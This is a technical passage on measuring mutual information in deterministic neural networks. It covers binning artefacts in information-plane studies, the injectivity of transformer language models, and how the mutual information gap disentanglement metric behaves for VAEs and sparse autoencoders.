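The inputs in the original experiment were 4,096 binary patterns, which have no density, so the theorem does not cover them. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, give the matching result for finite datasets. Tanh is strictly increasing, so for almost all weights the network keeps all the inputs distinct, and the log2 n formula gives

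I(X;Z) = log2 4096 = 12 bits

at every layer and every epoch, even in the output layer with its two units. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the changes in the plots came from errors of estimation. They called I(X;Z) "provably vacuous" in deterministic networks, the same words that Ness and colleagues later used about disentanglement measures.

The curves converged to 12 bits when Goldfeld and colleagues recalculated them with smaller and smaller bins. With the original 30 bins per unit, some layers could not have reached this value. The two output units have only 30 × 30 = 900 possible combinations of bins, so their binned entropy is at most log2 900 ≈ 9.8 bits.

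Computers round numbers, so a real network could still give different inputs the same activations. Saxe and colleagues checked this by making the bins as fine as the computer's own precision. Mutual information stayed at 12 bits in most layers throughout training. It fell only in the last and smallest layers of the tanh network, near the end, when some activations were so close to −1 or 1 that they rounded to the same number. This compression is real, but much smaller and later than in the original plots.

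Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had recognised that mutual information cannot distinguish a simple deterministic function from a complicated one, and they proposed adding a little noise. For the network's output, they suggested reading the sigmoid's value as a probability, which makes the predicted label random. But the hidden layers in their experiment had no noise, and the binning made the estimates vary.

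### What the binned value measures

The mutual information between the input and the binned layer equals the entropy of the binned layer, as in Do and Tran's binned estimates for deterministic units. This entropy is high when the inputs are spread over many cells and low when they are concentrated in a few, so Goldfeld and colleagues interpret it as a measure of clustering.

*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) illustrates this with 512 data points in four equally large classes. The binned entropy is log2 512 = 9 bits if every point has its own cell, 2 bits if the network pulls each class into a tight cluster in its own cell, and zero if all the points fall into a single cell. A fall from 9 bits to 2 would reflect something useful that the network had learned, even though the true mutual information stayed at 9 bits.

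Goldfeld and colleagues confirmed that deterministic networks form such clusters. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST and measured the distances between its representations of 10,000 images. After one epoch, representations of the same digit in the last two layers were already clearly closer together than those of different digits.

The binned entropy of whole layers did not show this clustering. Even with two bins per unit, it stayed at about 13.3 bits (log2 10,000) for every layer and epoch. A layer of 128 units with two bins each has 2^128 cells, so almost every image gets its own cell. The binned entropy of single units in the third layer, however, fell gradually during training. In wide layers, binning can therefore give the same constant as the exact calculation unless the analyst bins one unit at a time.

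Clustering also differs from disentanglement. If a layer stores two yes-or-no factors in separate units, its inputs form four clusters. Rotating these clusters mixes the factors, as in the earlier rotation examples, but the binned entropy remains 2 bits as long as each cluster has its own cell.

#### Rescaling a unit

Binned entropy, like the binned informativeness scores, depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose a ReLU unit's values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the bins have width 1/8. The values fill 8 bins equally, so the binned entropy is log2 8 = 3 bits. If we multiply the unit's incoming weights and bias by 4, its values spread from 0 to 4 and fill 32 bins equally, so the binned entropy rises to 5 bits. We can keep the network's outputs the same despite this increase by dividing the next layer's weights on this unit by 4.

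Dividing the incoming weights by 4 instead would leave only two occupied bins and reduce the estimate to 1 bit, which would look like compression in the information plane. Geiger notes that rescaling the activations has the same effect as changing the bin width. He therefore distinguishes two geometric causes of a falling estimate, which fixed bins cannot separate: the points may form tighter clusters, or the whole cloud may shrink.

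Fitting the bins to each unit's current range would remove the effect of scale, but the result would still depend on where the boundaries are. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly over each unit's tanh input, the output bins near −1 and 1 became very narrow, and most layers of the same network no longer showed compression.

#### Conflicting results with ReLU

Later studies disagreed about whether ReLU networks compress. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used bins that adapt to the activations. Some ReLU networks compressed and others did not, depending on their starting weights. The average over 50 networks showed no distinct phases. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists several studies that found compression with ReLU. One of these studies found compression on MNIST only when training included weight decay, a penalty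 that keeps weights small.

Geiger surveyed 20 studies of the information plane. Five found no compression and nine had inconsistent results. He argues that when studies use different estimators, their results conflict only superficially, because their graphs show different quantities under the same axis labels. I find this convincing, since the labelled quantity is infinite or constant for most of these networks, and the studies may all be correct about the binned quantities they measured.

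The binned values also break the rule that a layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer before it, since it receives nothing else. Geiger describes a network with layer widths 12-3-2-12-2-2 in which the 12-unit layer had a higher estimate than the two-unit layer before it throughout training, because the wider layer has more cells.

### ReLU and step activations

Amjad and Geiger's theorem excludes ReLU and step functions because their flat sections can map a whole region of inputs to the same output. A step function outputs one of two values, so a layer of k such units has at most 2^k different states, and I(X;Z) is at most k bits. I(X;Z) is therefore finite and can change during training, even with continuous inputs.

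With ReLU, the result depends on where the flat sections lie. Amjad and Geiger use a small network with two ReLU units whose output is

f(x) = ReLU(x − a) − ReLU(x − a − b).

This is zero up to x = a, rises linearly until x = a + b, and then stays at b. Suppose X is uniform on two intervals, from 0 to 0.25 and from 0.75 to 1, and set b = 0.2. With a = 0.4, the slope lies in the gap between the intervals. All inputs in the first interval give 0 and all inputs in the second give 0.2, so I(X;Z) is exactly 1 bit. With a = 0.3, the slope is still in the gap and I(X;Z) is still 1 bit. With a = 0.2, the inputs between 0.2 and 0.25 fall on the slope. They make up only 10% of the probability, but their outputs take a continuous range of values, so the mutual information is infinite.

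The exception makes the mutual information finite in some ReLU networks, but not sensitive. In this example it jumps between 1 bit and infinity and is constant between jumps. For any deterministic network on a finite dataset, I(X;Z) is likewise piecewise constant, and changes only when the network starts or stops mapping two inputs to the same Z. Amjad and Geiger note that the gradient of the mutual information with respect to the weights is therefore zero almost everywhere, which makes it an unsuitable objective for the usual training methods.

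ReLU networks do not always merge many inputs. In the MNIST experiments by Saxe and colleagues, the estimated mutual information for the ReLU layers approached log2 10,000 bits, the maximum for the 10,000 test images, even with bins 0.5 wide and layers of only 20 units. Merging matters more in networks with few possible activations. Geiger describes experiments on networks whose weights and hidden activations are all −1 or 1, including one on the same 4,096 patterns. The estimates of I(X;Z) fell while information about the label rose, without a separate compression phase. Since each unit could take only two values, the fall in I(X;Z) could be a real loss of information.

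Classifiers can generalise without losing information. Amjad and Geiger cite networks that are invertible by design and matched the best classification results of their time. I(X;Z) is the same at every layer of such a network, whatever its weights.

### Finite inputs and generalisation bounds

In *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023), Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues defended using these quantities to bound the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a network's average loss on new data and on its training data. Every information term in the bound is finite when the set of possible inputs is finite.

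For an encoder that does not depend on the n training examples, such as one trained earlier on other data, they proved that the gap is at most roughly

√((I(X;Z|Y) + 1) / n),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here I(X;Z|Y) is the information about the input that the representation contains beyond the label. If the encoder learns from the same n examples, the bound also needs a term for how much information the encoder contains about the training set. Without this term, a network could memorise the examples and still have a low I(X;Z|Y).

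The full formula includes the conditional entropy H(Z|X,Y), which Kawaguchi and colleagues note is zero for a deterministic encoder. This isn't a problem for the bound, which gets tighter as the term gets smaller and remains true even if the term is the same for every network. A disentanglement metric, however, has to give different networks different scores.

The bound is less useful for comparing networks that keep all inputs distinct. In the small tanh classifier, the input contains about 0.99 bits of information about the label, so

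I(X;Z|Y) = 12 − 0.99 = 11.01 bits

at every layer and epoch. This term cannot explain why one such network generalises better than another. Any difference in the bound would have to come from its other terms, such as the information that the encoder contains about the training set.

Kawaguchi and colleagues also extended the bound to networks with infinite mutual information by binning the representation and adding a penalty. The penalty is twice the largest change in the loss when the rest of the network receives the binned activations instead of the exact ones. Wider bins reduce the information term but can increase the penalty, so widening them cannot improve the bound indefinitely.

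This also solves the rescaling problem. When we multiplied the ReLU unit's values by 4 and divided the next layer's weights by 4, the loss became four times less sensitive to a given change in the unit. Bins of width 1/2 then cause the same penalty as bins of width 1/8 did before, and the binned entropy is again 3 bits. The bin width now depends on how the network uses the unit instead of being arbitrary. The binned value still measures how finely the layer separates inputs, not whether each unit represents one factor.

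In experiments on 540 image classifiers, Kawaguchi and colleagues found that estimates of I(X;Z), averaged over the layers, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the generalisation gap in the loss. Their best measure, which added the information between the weights and the training set, reached 0.86. The linear correlations were much further apart, at 0.21 for the average and 0.85 for the best measure. The classifiers were deterministic, and the researchers added noise to the representations only to calculate the estimates. The exact I(X;Z) would have been the same for all networks that kept the same number of images distinct, so the correlations probably reflect how far apart the networks placed the images relative to the added noise.

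## Transformer language models that keep every prompt distinct

A language model receives its prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are both finite, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and so is the mutual information between a prompt and its representation. For the most common architecture, however, training cannot change this mutual information, because the network almost certainly gives every prompt its own representation, as the small tanh classifier did with its 4,096 inputs.

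*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved this for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most large language models. At each layer, the model computes a vector for every token, called the token's hidden state. A token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state reflects the whole prompt. The model uses this state to predict the next token.

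The theorem requires smooth components, starting weights drawn from a distribution with a density (such as a Gaussian), and a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the probability that any two prompts share a last-token state is zero.

### Why collisions have probability zero

"Smooth" here means real-analytic, meaning that near any point the function equals a convergent power series. Polynomials, exponentials and tanh are real-analytic, and so are their sums, products and compositions. A transformer with smooth activation functions combines such operations, so its last-token state for a given prompt is a real-analytic function of the weights.

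Take two different prompts s and s′, and write r(s;θ) for the last-token state of s when the weights are θ. The squared distance between the two states,

D(θ) = ‖r(s;θ) − r(s′;θ)‖²,

is also real-analytic, and the prompts collide exactly where D(θ) = 0. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. To show that D is not zero everywhere, we only need one choice of weights that separates the two prompts.

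Nikolaou and colleagues construct such weights by hand. If the prompts differ in their last token, they switch off the rest of the network so that the state depends only on that token's embedding (its initial vector) and position, then give the two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts differ earlier, they make one attention head, which moves information between positions, attend almost entirely to the first token that differs.

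To illustrate the collision set, consider a toy model with only two tokens, whose embeddings u and v it turns into the states tanh(wu) and tanh(wv). The states are equal only if w = 0 or u = v. Each equation describes a plane in the three-dimensional space of weights (w, u, v), so randomly drawn weights satisfy one of them with probability zero. With ReLU instead of tanh, the states are also equal whenever wu and wv are both negative, which happens a quarter of the time for independent Gaussian weights.

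There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the union of their collision sets has measure zero, and random starting weights avoid it. Training could change this only by squeezing a region of positive volume into that union. Nikolaou and colleagues rule this out by examining the factor by which a gradient step scales volume around each point. This factor is real-analytic and not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else the step is locally invertible and cannot squeeze a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero. The weights therefore still have a density after every step, whichever training examples the step uses.

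*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) had already shown that transformers are almost surely injective at random initialisation. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the later result to the last-token state at each layer and to optimisers such as Adam, which are closer to what engineers use to train language models.

### The consequence for mutual information

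Nikolaou and colleagues state their theorem in terms of distinct states, but its consequence for information follows directly. As in any deterministic network that keeps its inputs distinct, H(state|prompt) and H(prompt|state) are both zero, so

I(prompt;state) = H(prompt).

For 100,000 equally likely prompts, this mutual information is 16.6 bits both before and after training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem to a model's next-token probabilities. If the extension holds, these probabilities also have 16.6 bits of mutual information with the prompt.

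The proof also appears to work if we delete one unit from the state, since we can choose embeddings that differ in the remaining units. If so, no unit holds information about the prompt that the others lack, and Do and Tran's WSEPIN is zero for every such model, regardless of how cleanly its units represent the properties of the text.

### Billions of prompt pairs without a collision

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in models from six families, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. They collected 100,000 prompts from sources including Wikipedia, general web text and Python code, and compared the last-token states of all pairs, about 5 billion. They counted two states as a collision if they were within 10⁻⁶ of each other, and found no collisions at any layer. The table gives the smallest distance between any two prompts' states in four of the models.

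| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The paper gives a different final-layer minimum for Llama, 1.274, but both values are hundreds of thousands of times the threshold. The closest pairs were typically pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

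In a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the 10 prompts with the closest states and added every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3-1B, again without a collision. They also recovered their test prompts exactly from the hidden states at all positions in one layer. These tests cover a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. Von Strauss also found no collisions in Llama and Qwen models, but notes that such results support injectivity without proving it.

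The distances in the table grow with depth, but this does not necessarily mean that later layers separate prompts better. Von Strauss found that the distances grew largely because the states themselves got larger. Dividing the distances by the average state size at each layer left them roughly stable.

In an experiment relevant to the information bottleneck theory, Nikolaou and colleagues appended the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", to 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The next token was "dog" every time, so a representation that kept only what this prediction needed could have merged all 10,000 prompts. But the prompts stayed distinct in the final layer, where the smallest distance between any two was 3.5 in Mistral, 6.2 in Llama and 18.9 in Phi. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also points out that training does not guarantee an optimal bottleneck and that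 a model's output may contain information irrelevant to its prediction.

### Rounding

The theorem assumes that weights and states are real numbers. With finite precision, some prompts must share a state if the context is long enough. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) calculates that a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers can hold 32,768 bits, enough to identify about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. There are more possible prompts of 2,000 tokens than possible vectors, so at least two of these prompts must share a state. Most of these prompts are random strings of tokens, however, so the collisions need not occur among texts that people write.

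Engineers often quantise models by storing their numbers with fewer bits. Rounding restricts the weights to a grid that has no volume in the space of possible weights, so the theorem no longer applies. Nikolaou and colleagues still found no collisions in three models with 4-bit and 8-bit weights, and the smallest final-layer distances were 1.5 to 5.2 times those at full precision.

Von Strauss rounded the states instead of the weights. Rounding a state of d units with step δ moves it by at most δ√d/2, so two prompts stay distinct if their states are more than δ√d apart. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 8-bit rounding caused no collisions, while 4-bit rounding caused 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. Among 100,000 prompts, that many collisions would lower the mutual information by at most 0.03 bits out of 16.6.

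The theory also doesn't cover rounding during training. Von Strauss excludes low-precision updates and gradient clipping, which limits the size of each step, because either could in principle push the weights into the collision set. Both are common when training large models, so the evidence that these models are injective comes mainly from the tests.

### Activation functions and expert routing

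ReLU breaks the proof because D can be zero on a whole region of weights without being zero everywhere, as in the toy model. Real transformers have residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. With a residual connection, the toy states become u + ReLU(wu) and v + ReLU(wv), and the probability of a collision is zero again. ReLU transformers may therefore also keep prompts distinct, but this example does not prove this for full networks. Von Strauss expects that a similar theory could cover ReLU but does not develop it.

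Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 language models, found that all use smooth activation functions, and concluded that the theorem applies to them directly. I think this conclusion is too broad, because several of the models, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, are mixtures of experts, which send each token to only a few of their subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks is all-or-nothing, so a small change in the weights can make the state jump, and the network as a whole is not real-analytic. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) notes that when two subnetworks are nearly tied, rounding errors can also change which one the model selects.

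### Single units and earlier tokens

Disentanglement metrics often examine one unit at a time. With real numbers, the proof seems to extend to single units, since each unit is a real-analytic function of the weights and, for any two prompts, some choice of weights gives it different values. Every unit's mutual information with the prompt would then equal H(prompt).

Finite precision matters much more for one unit than for a whole state. Suppose a unit's values for 100,000 prompts are spread evenly between 1 and 2. In 32-bit precision, almost all the values are different, and the mutual information is about 16.6 bits. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in language models, has only 128 values in this range, so the mutual information is about 7 bits. If we add 63 to every value, the format has only 64, 64.5 and 65 to represent them, and the mutual information falls to 1.5 bits. The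 number format acts like a set of bins, so the mutual information can differ between units, but much of the difference has nothing to do with what the units represent.

The state at an earlier token cannot identify the whole prompt. Two prompts that share their first five tokens have identical states at the fifth, because the model has not yet used any token that differs. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) describes the theorem as showing that two prompts have distinct states "at all token positions", which is not true of each position separately. Von Strauss notes that the same kind of argument works for earlier positions. The mutual information at the fifth token would then be the entropy of the first five tokens, which again does not depend on the weights.

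### Information that later layers cannot use

Injectivity guarantees that two states differ, but not that they differ enough to affect the model's answer. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino et al., 2024) proves that if one prompt repeats the last token once more than another, their last-token states become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer, provided that the influence of token positions fades with distance. Attention takes a weighted average over tokens, and one more copy of the last token barely changes that average.

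They then asked Gemma 7B to count the ones in a sequence of ones, with and without an extra one. At about 50 digits, the difference between the two sequences' states was close to the limit of the computer's precision. Once rounding makes two states equal, the model has to give both prompts the same answer, so it must miscount at least one of them. This is compatible with the theorem, which allows distances to be arbitrarily small as long as they are positive. Nikolaou and colleagues did not see distances shrink with length in GPT-2, but they used ordinary text instead of long repetitions.

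Similar tokens can cause the same problem. *TIDE* (2026) found pairs of sentences, differing in one token, whose states stayed close together through most layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. It also derives a bound under which no feed-forward layer, however wide, can separate such a pair without destabilising the model's response to other inputs. *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (2025) found that representations of similar tokens often overlap in the deeper layers of a Llama-type model.

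Sutter and colleagues showed that the presence of information in a model's hidden state can easily mislead researchers. They tested whether language models distinguish two sentence patterns, using prompts such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the answer depends on who was named last. They trained an invertible function to transform the hidden state so that a chosen part encoded which pattern the prompt followed. They then swapped this part between prompts and checked whether the answer changed as expected.

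In a model with 410 million parameters, swaps that used a powerful enough function worked almost perfectly at every stage of training and even before training began, although the model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Simpler functions succeeded only later in training, and linear ones came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. The mutual information between prompt and state would have been the same throughout, while the pattern became much easier to extract.

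## The mutual information gap on deterministic units

The mutual information gap (MIG) compares each unit with labels for the factors of variation instead of with the whole input, so H(Z|X) does not appear in it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, defined it as

MIG = (1/K) Σ_k [I(z_best;v_k) − I(z_second;v_k)] / H(v_k),

where v_1 to v_K are the labelled factors, and z_best and z_second are the units with the most and second-most mutual information with v_k. For example, horizontal position in dSprites has 32 values and an entropy of 5 bits. If the best unit has 4 bits of information about it and the second-best has 1 bit, this factor contributes (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6 to the average.

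Chen and colleagues subtract the second-best unit's mutual information for two reasons. First, if a rotation has mixed the factors, several units contain a fair amount of information about each factor, so the gap is small. Second, if one unit already represents a factor reliably, another unit with the same information is redundant, and the subtraction penalizes it.

For a discrete factor, every term in the formula is finite. Mutual information is I(z_j;v_k) = H(v_k) − H(v_k|z_j), and neither entropy is negative, so I(z_j;v_k) is at most H(v_k). MIG is therefore between 0 and 1, whether the unit is random or deterministic.

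The mutual information gap still depends on the encoder's noise. To estimate I(z_j;v_k), Chen and colleagues average q(z_j|x) over all the images that share a value of the factor, and compare the entropy of this mixture with the entropy of z_j over the whole dataset. For the scale factor in dSprites, each mixture combines 122,880 Gaussians, one for each image of that scale. The Gaussians overlap, so a value of z_j could have come from many images. It identifies the scale only if most of those images have the same scale. Without noise, each Gaussian shrinks to a point, and a value of z_j may come from only one image.

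### Eight images with a score of 0 or 1

Suppose a dataset has eight images, one for each combination of three binary properties A, B and C. A and B are the labelled factors. C has no label, like shape in the dSprites experiments by Chen and colleagues, who treated it as noise. A deterministic network has two units:

z_1 = A + 0.1B + 0.01C
z_2 = B + 0.1A + 0.01C

MIG is 0 for this network, although most people would call it well disentangled, since z_1 mostly follows A and z_2 mostly follows B. The unit z_1 takes the eight values 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.11, 1, 1.01, 1.1 and 1.11, so we can read A from the digit before the decimal point and B from the first digit after it. The same is true of z_2 with the factors exchanged. Each unit therefore has 1 bit of information about A and 1 bit about B, so both gaps are 1 − 1 = 0.

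Chen and colleagues point out that I(z_j;v_k) is maximal when the unit z_j is an invertible function of the factor v_k. It is also maximal when the unit encodes the factor along with anything else, however little the factor changes the unit's value.

If we divide the values into two bins with a cut at 0.5, the bin of z_1 is A and the bin of z_2 is B, so MIG is 1. The table shows the score for other numbers of equal-width bins between each unit's lowest and highest value.

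| Number of equal bins | MIG |
|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.69 |
| 12 or more | 0 |

Every row uses the same network. With 10 bins, each bin is 0.111 wide and the values 0 to 0.11 all fall into the first one, which hides B. With 12 bins, 0.01 and 0.1 fall into different bins, so B is visible again. Chen and colleagues considered it an advantage that no choice of settings biases MIG, but in the binned version, the number of bins can move the score over its whole range.

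In a VAE, the encoder's noise limits the resolution instead. If the eight values above were the means of a Gaussian encoder, MIG would be about 0.84 with σ = 0.1, 0.52 with σ = 0.05 and 0 with σ = 0.01. These scores also depend on the resolution, but σ is part of the trained model.

MIG can also be too high. Suppose z_1 = A + 2B and z_2 is constant. Then z_1 contains everything about both factors and z_2 contains nothing, so both gaps and MIG are 1, although z_1 is completely entangled. *FAVAE* (2019) describes this problem for simple data that a model can reconstruct from a single unit, and its experiments excluded such cases. This failure does not depend on whether the encoder has noise.

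Do and Tran proposed a variant, JEMMIG, to detect it. JEMMIG is the joint entropy of the best unit and the factor, minus the gap, so lower is better. It is 0 for a unit that outputs exactly A, and 1 bit for one that outputs A + 2B. But the joint entropy reintroduces the problem with stored examples. For the nearly clean units z_1 and z_2 in the eight-image dataset, the exact JEMMIG is 3 bits, the worst possible value.

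### Continuous inputs

The exact MIG is 0 in this example because every image has its own value of z_1. With continuous inputs, a single unit often has to give many inputs the same value. For example, no continuous function can give a different number to every pair of horizontal and vertical positions.

Suppose the two positions, a and b, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Factor A is whether the object is in the right half of the image (a > 0.5), and factor B is whether it is in the upper half (b > 0.5). The two units are a + cb and b + ca, where c is the strength of the unwanted trace of the other position. With c = 0.1, a value of 0.55 in the first unit could come from a = 0.55 and b = 0, from a = 0.45 and b = 1, or from anything in between. So this value gives no information about B, even if we know it with perfect precision.

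Integrating over all positions gives, for c up to 0.5,

MIG = 1 − 1.08c.

The MIG score is 0.99 for a 1% trace, 0.89 for a 10% trace, 0.46 for a 50% trace, and 0 for the thoroughly mixed units a + b and a − b. Although the network is deterministic and I(X;Z) is infinite, MIG ranks these representations sensibly without added noise or bins.

This result applies to the true distribution of inputs. In a random sample of 10,000 inputs, every unit would almost certainly have 10,000 different values, and treating each value as its own category would make MIG 0 again. Binning is a legitimate solution here, because each of 20 bins would contain hundreds of inputs, enough to estimate how often A and B occur in it. As the sample grows, we can make the bins finer and approach the true score. Finer bins also approach the true score in the eight-image dataset, but that score is 0 and useless. Whether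 binned MIG estimates something meaningful therefore depends on whether the unit itself gives the same value to inputs with different factor values.

### Twenty bins and the encoder's mean

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 12,000 VAE-type models on seven datasets and released the code for their metrics. To calculate MIG, they took the encoder's mean for each of 10,000 images instead of using the full distribution q(z|x), divided each unit's values into 20 bins, and calculated the mutual information from the counts.

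Other papers adopted this procedure. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) uses the same mean, number of bins and number of images. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) uses 20 bins for dSprites but 50 for another dataset, so its scores on the two datasets have different resolutions.

The mean is a fixed function of the input, so computing MIG this way treats a VAE as a deterministic network, and the bins alone determine the resolution at which each unit is measured. In the eight-image example, the nearly clean network would score 0 with 20 bins.

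Twenty bins can also be too few. A unit that outputs horizontal position perfectly has 32 evenly spaced values, so 12 of the bins contain two values each and 8 contain one. The binned unit then has 4.25 bits of information about a factor with 5 bits of entropy, so the best possible score is 0.85. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study by Locatello and colleagues, also uses 20 bins for the factor's entropy, which would remove this limit.

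Binning works much worse for groups of units. *DisUnknown* (2021) assigns several units to each factor and considers measuring their joint information with the label. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of units. With too few samples, even a randomly initialised encoder appears to have almost perfect information about every factor, because almost every image gets its own combination of bins, as in the wide layers that Goldfeld and colleagues binned. The paper instead uses the best single unit in each group.

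For single units, the binned scores do seem to measure something real. Locatello and colleagues found that, on a noisy version of dSprites, MIG correlated strongly with a score based on trained predictors. This correlation would be unlikely if the MIG scores were only an artifact of binning.

#### Correlated means and uncorrelated samples

Replacing samples with means can change the result considerably. Locatello and colleagues measured total correlation, which is zero when all units are independent, by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the units. Most of the training methods they compared penalise dependence between sampled units. As they strengthened the penalty, total correlation generally fell for the samples but rose for the means. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, whose penalty applies directly to the covariance of the means.

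Two units can have strongly correlated means even when their samples look independent. Suppose the means each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.995 to each unit. The variance of each sampled unit is 0.01 + 0.99 = 1, while their covariance is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. The samples therefore have a correlation of only 0.009. A strong penalty can produce this result by shrinking the means relative to the noise, without separating the information in them.

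An independence result for a VAE's samples therefore does not carry over to a deterministic network that uses the same means.

### Do and Tran's robust version

Do and Tran called the implementation by Locatello and colleagues theoretically incorrect because it uses only the mean of q(z|x) and because the range and width of its bins differ between units. On dSprites, this implementation usually gave higher scores than the original MIG to β-VAEs with β of 20 or more. Do and Tran suggested that the encoders of these models are very noisy, which the mean does not show.

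Both choices can make an uninformative unit look informative. Suppose a VAE unit has the mean 0.001a, where a is the horizontal position from 0 to 31, and noise with a standard deviation of about 1. A sample from this unit contains almost no information about position. But if we use the mean instead and divide its range into 20 bins, the unit gets the same 4.25 bits as one that outputs a.

The first objection does not apply to a deterministic network. The second is more complicated, because bins set by each unit's range are unaffected by rescaling but sensitive to extreme values. If 9,999 of a unit's 10,000 values lie between 0 and 1 and the other is 100, each of the 20 bins is about 5 wide and the first contains all 9,999.

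Do and Tran's Robust MIG (RMIG) takes the same difference between the best and second-best unit but estimates it differently. The original method starts from a factor value and needs the distribution of images with that value, which is known only for synthetic datasets. RMIG starts from the images and uses the distribution of labels for each one, so it also works with photographs and continuous factors. It averages the whole of q(z_i|x) over the images, using the same fixed bins as Do and Tran's informativeness scores. Do and Tran prefer not to divide by H(v_k), because dividing favours factors with very unequal classes.

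RMIG and the original MIG gave almost the same scores on dSprites. Carbonneau and colleagues treat the two as one metric because the difference in how they handle the input space disappears when we calculate mutual information directly from the units' values.

Do and Tran also applied RMIG to their deterministic adversarial autoencoder (AAE). These are the scores on dSprites with 100 bins, divided by H(v_k) so that 1 is the maximum.

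| Model | Shape | Scale | Rotation | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.241 | 0.714 | 0.052 | 0.720 | 0.726 |
| β-VAE | 0.048 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 0.413 | 0.419 |
| AAE | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.010 | 0.393 | 0.451 |

The AAE's scores differ plausibly between factors, with position scoring much higher than shape. Do and Tran found that the scores of all three models agreed with what they saw when they varied single units, so RMIG can give useful results for a deterministic encoder. But if each unit had a different value for every image, the exact scores in the AAE's row would all be 0. In that case, the reported scores depend on the bin width of 0.08, while in the other two rows the encoder's noise also limits the resolution.

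Do and Tran found that RMIG was low with few bins and stable above 200 bins, and that the number of bins did not change the ranking of the models. They also showed that the binned mutual information approaches the unbinned value as the bins get finer. This value reflects what the unit represents when the encoder is noisy, but with a deterministic encoder and a finite dataset it can be H(v_k) for every unit, in which case the score eventually falls to 0. A stable score over a moderate range of bin counts is reassuring, but for a deterministic network we would need to report that range.

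### A score of zero for a sparse autoencoder

Researchers now also use MIG on the internal states of language models. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a model's hidden state from a much longer vector in which most units are zero, in the hope that each unit will stand for one concept. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added a second training stage that uses labels to tie each chosen concept to its own unit, or slot. The encoder multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, adds a bias and applies ReLU, so it is deterministic.

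One test of the method used GPT-2 and questions about 1,000 fictional people. Each question asked for one of six facts, such as a birth date or an employer, and the type of fact was the concept. A harder test used two-step questions about 20 relations between people, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?"

| Test | AlignSAE | Standard sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| One step, 6 concepts | 0.173 | 0.000 |
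| Two steps, 20 concepts | 0.035 | 0.004 |

The paper's abstract describes these results as a 9 to ∞ times improvement, with the infinity coming from division by the zero in the first row. The appendix with the scores gives the formula for MIG but no estimator or number of bins, so we cannot tell how finely the calculation distinguished the units' values.

A gap of zero means only that the two best units tied. They could tie because both identify the concept completely, as in the eight-image example, or because neither contains any information about it. Yang, Guo and colleagues attribute the zero they measured to a standard sparse autoencoder having no incentive to store a concept in a single unit, so that it spreads the concept over many. They also found that the average activity for one concept was spread over hundreds or thousands of units, which supports this explanation. But partial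 information spread over many units would usually leave the best unit slightly ahead, and the paper reports exactly 0.000 for all six concepts.

The meaning of the standard sparse autoencoder's zero score also depends on which units were compared. The appendix describes MIG as a comparison between concept labels and the supervised slots, which a standard sparse autoencoder does not have. If the comparison used the units in the same six positions, these were an arbitrary six out of 10,006 and may have been inactive on almost every question. If it used all 10,006, two equally good units for each concept would be enough to produce a score of zero. In either case, the zero does not show that the standard autoencoder lacks a unit for a concept.

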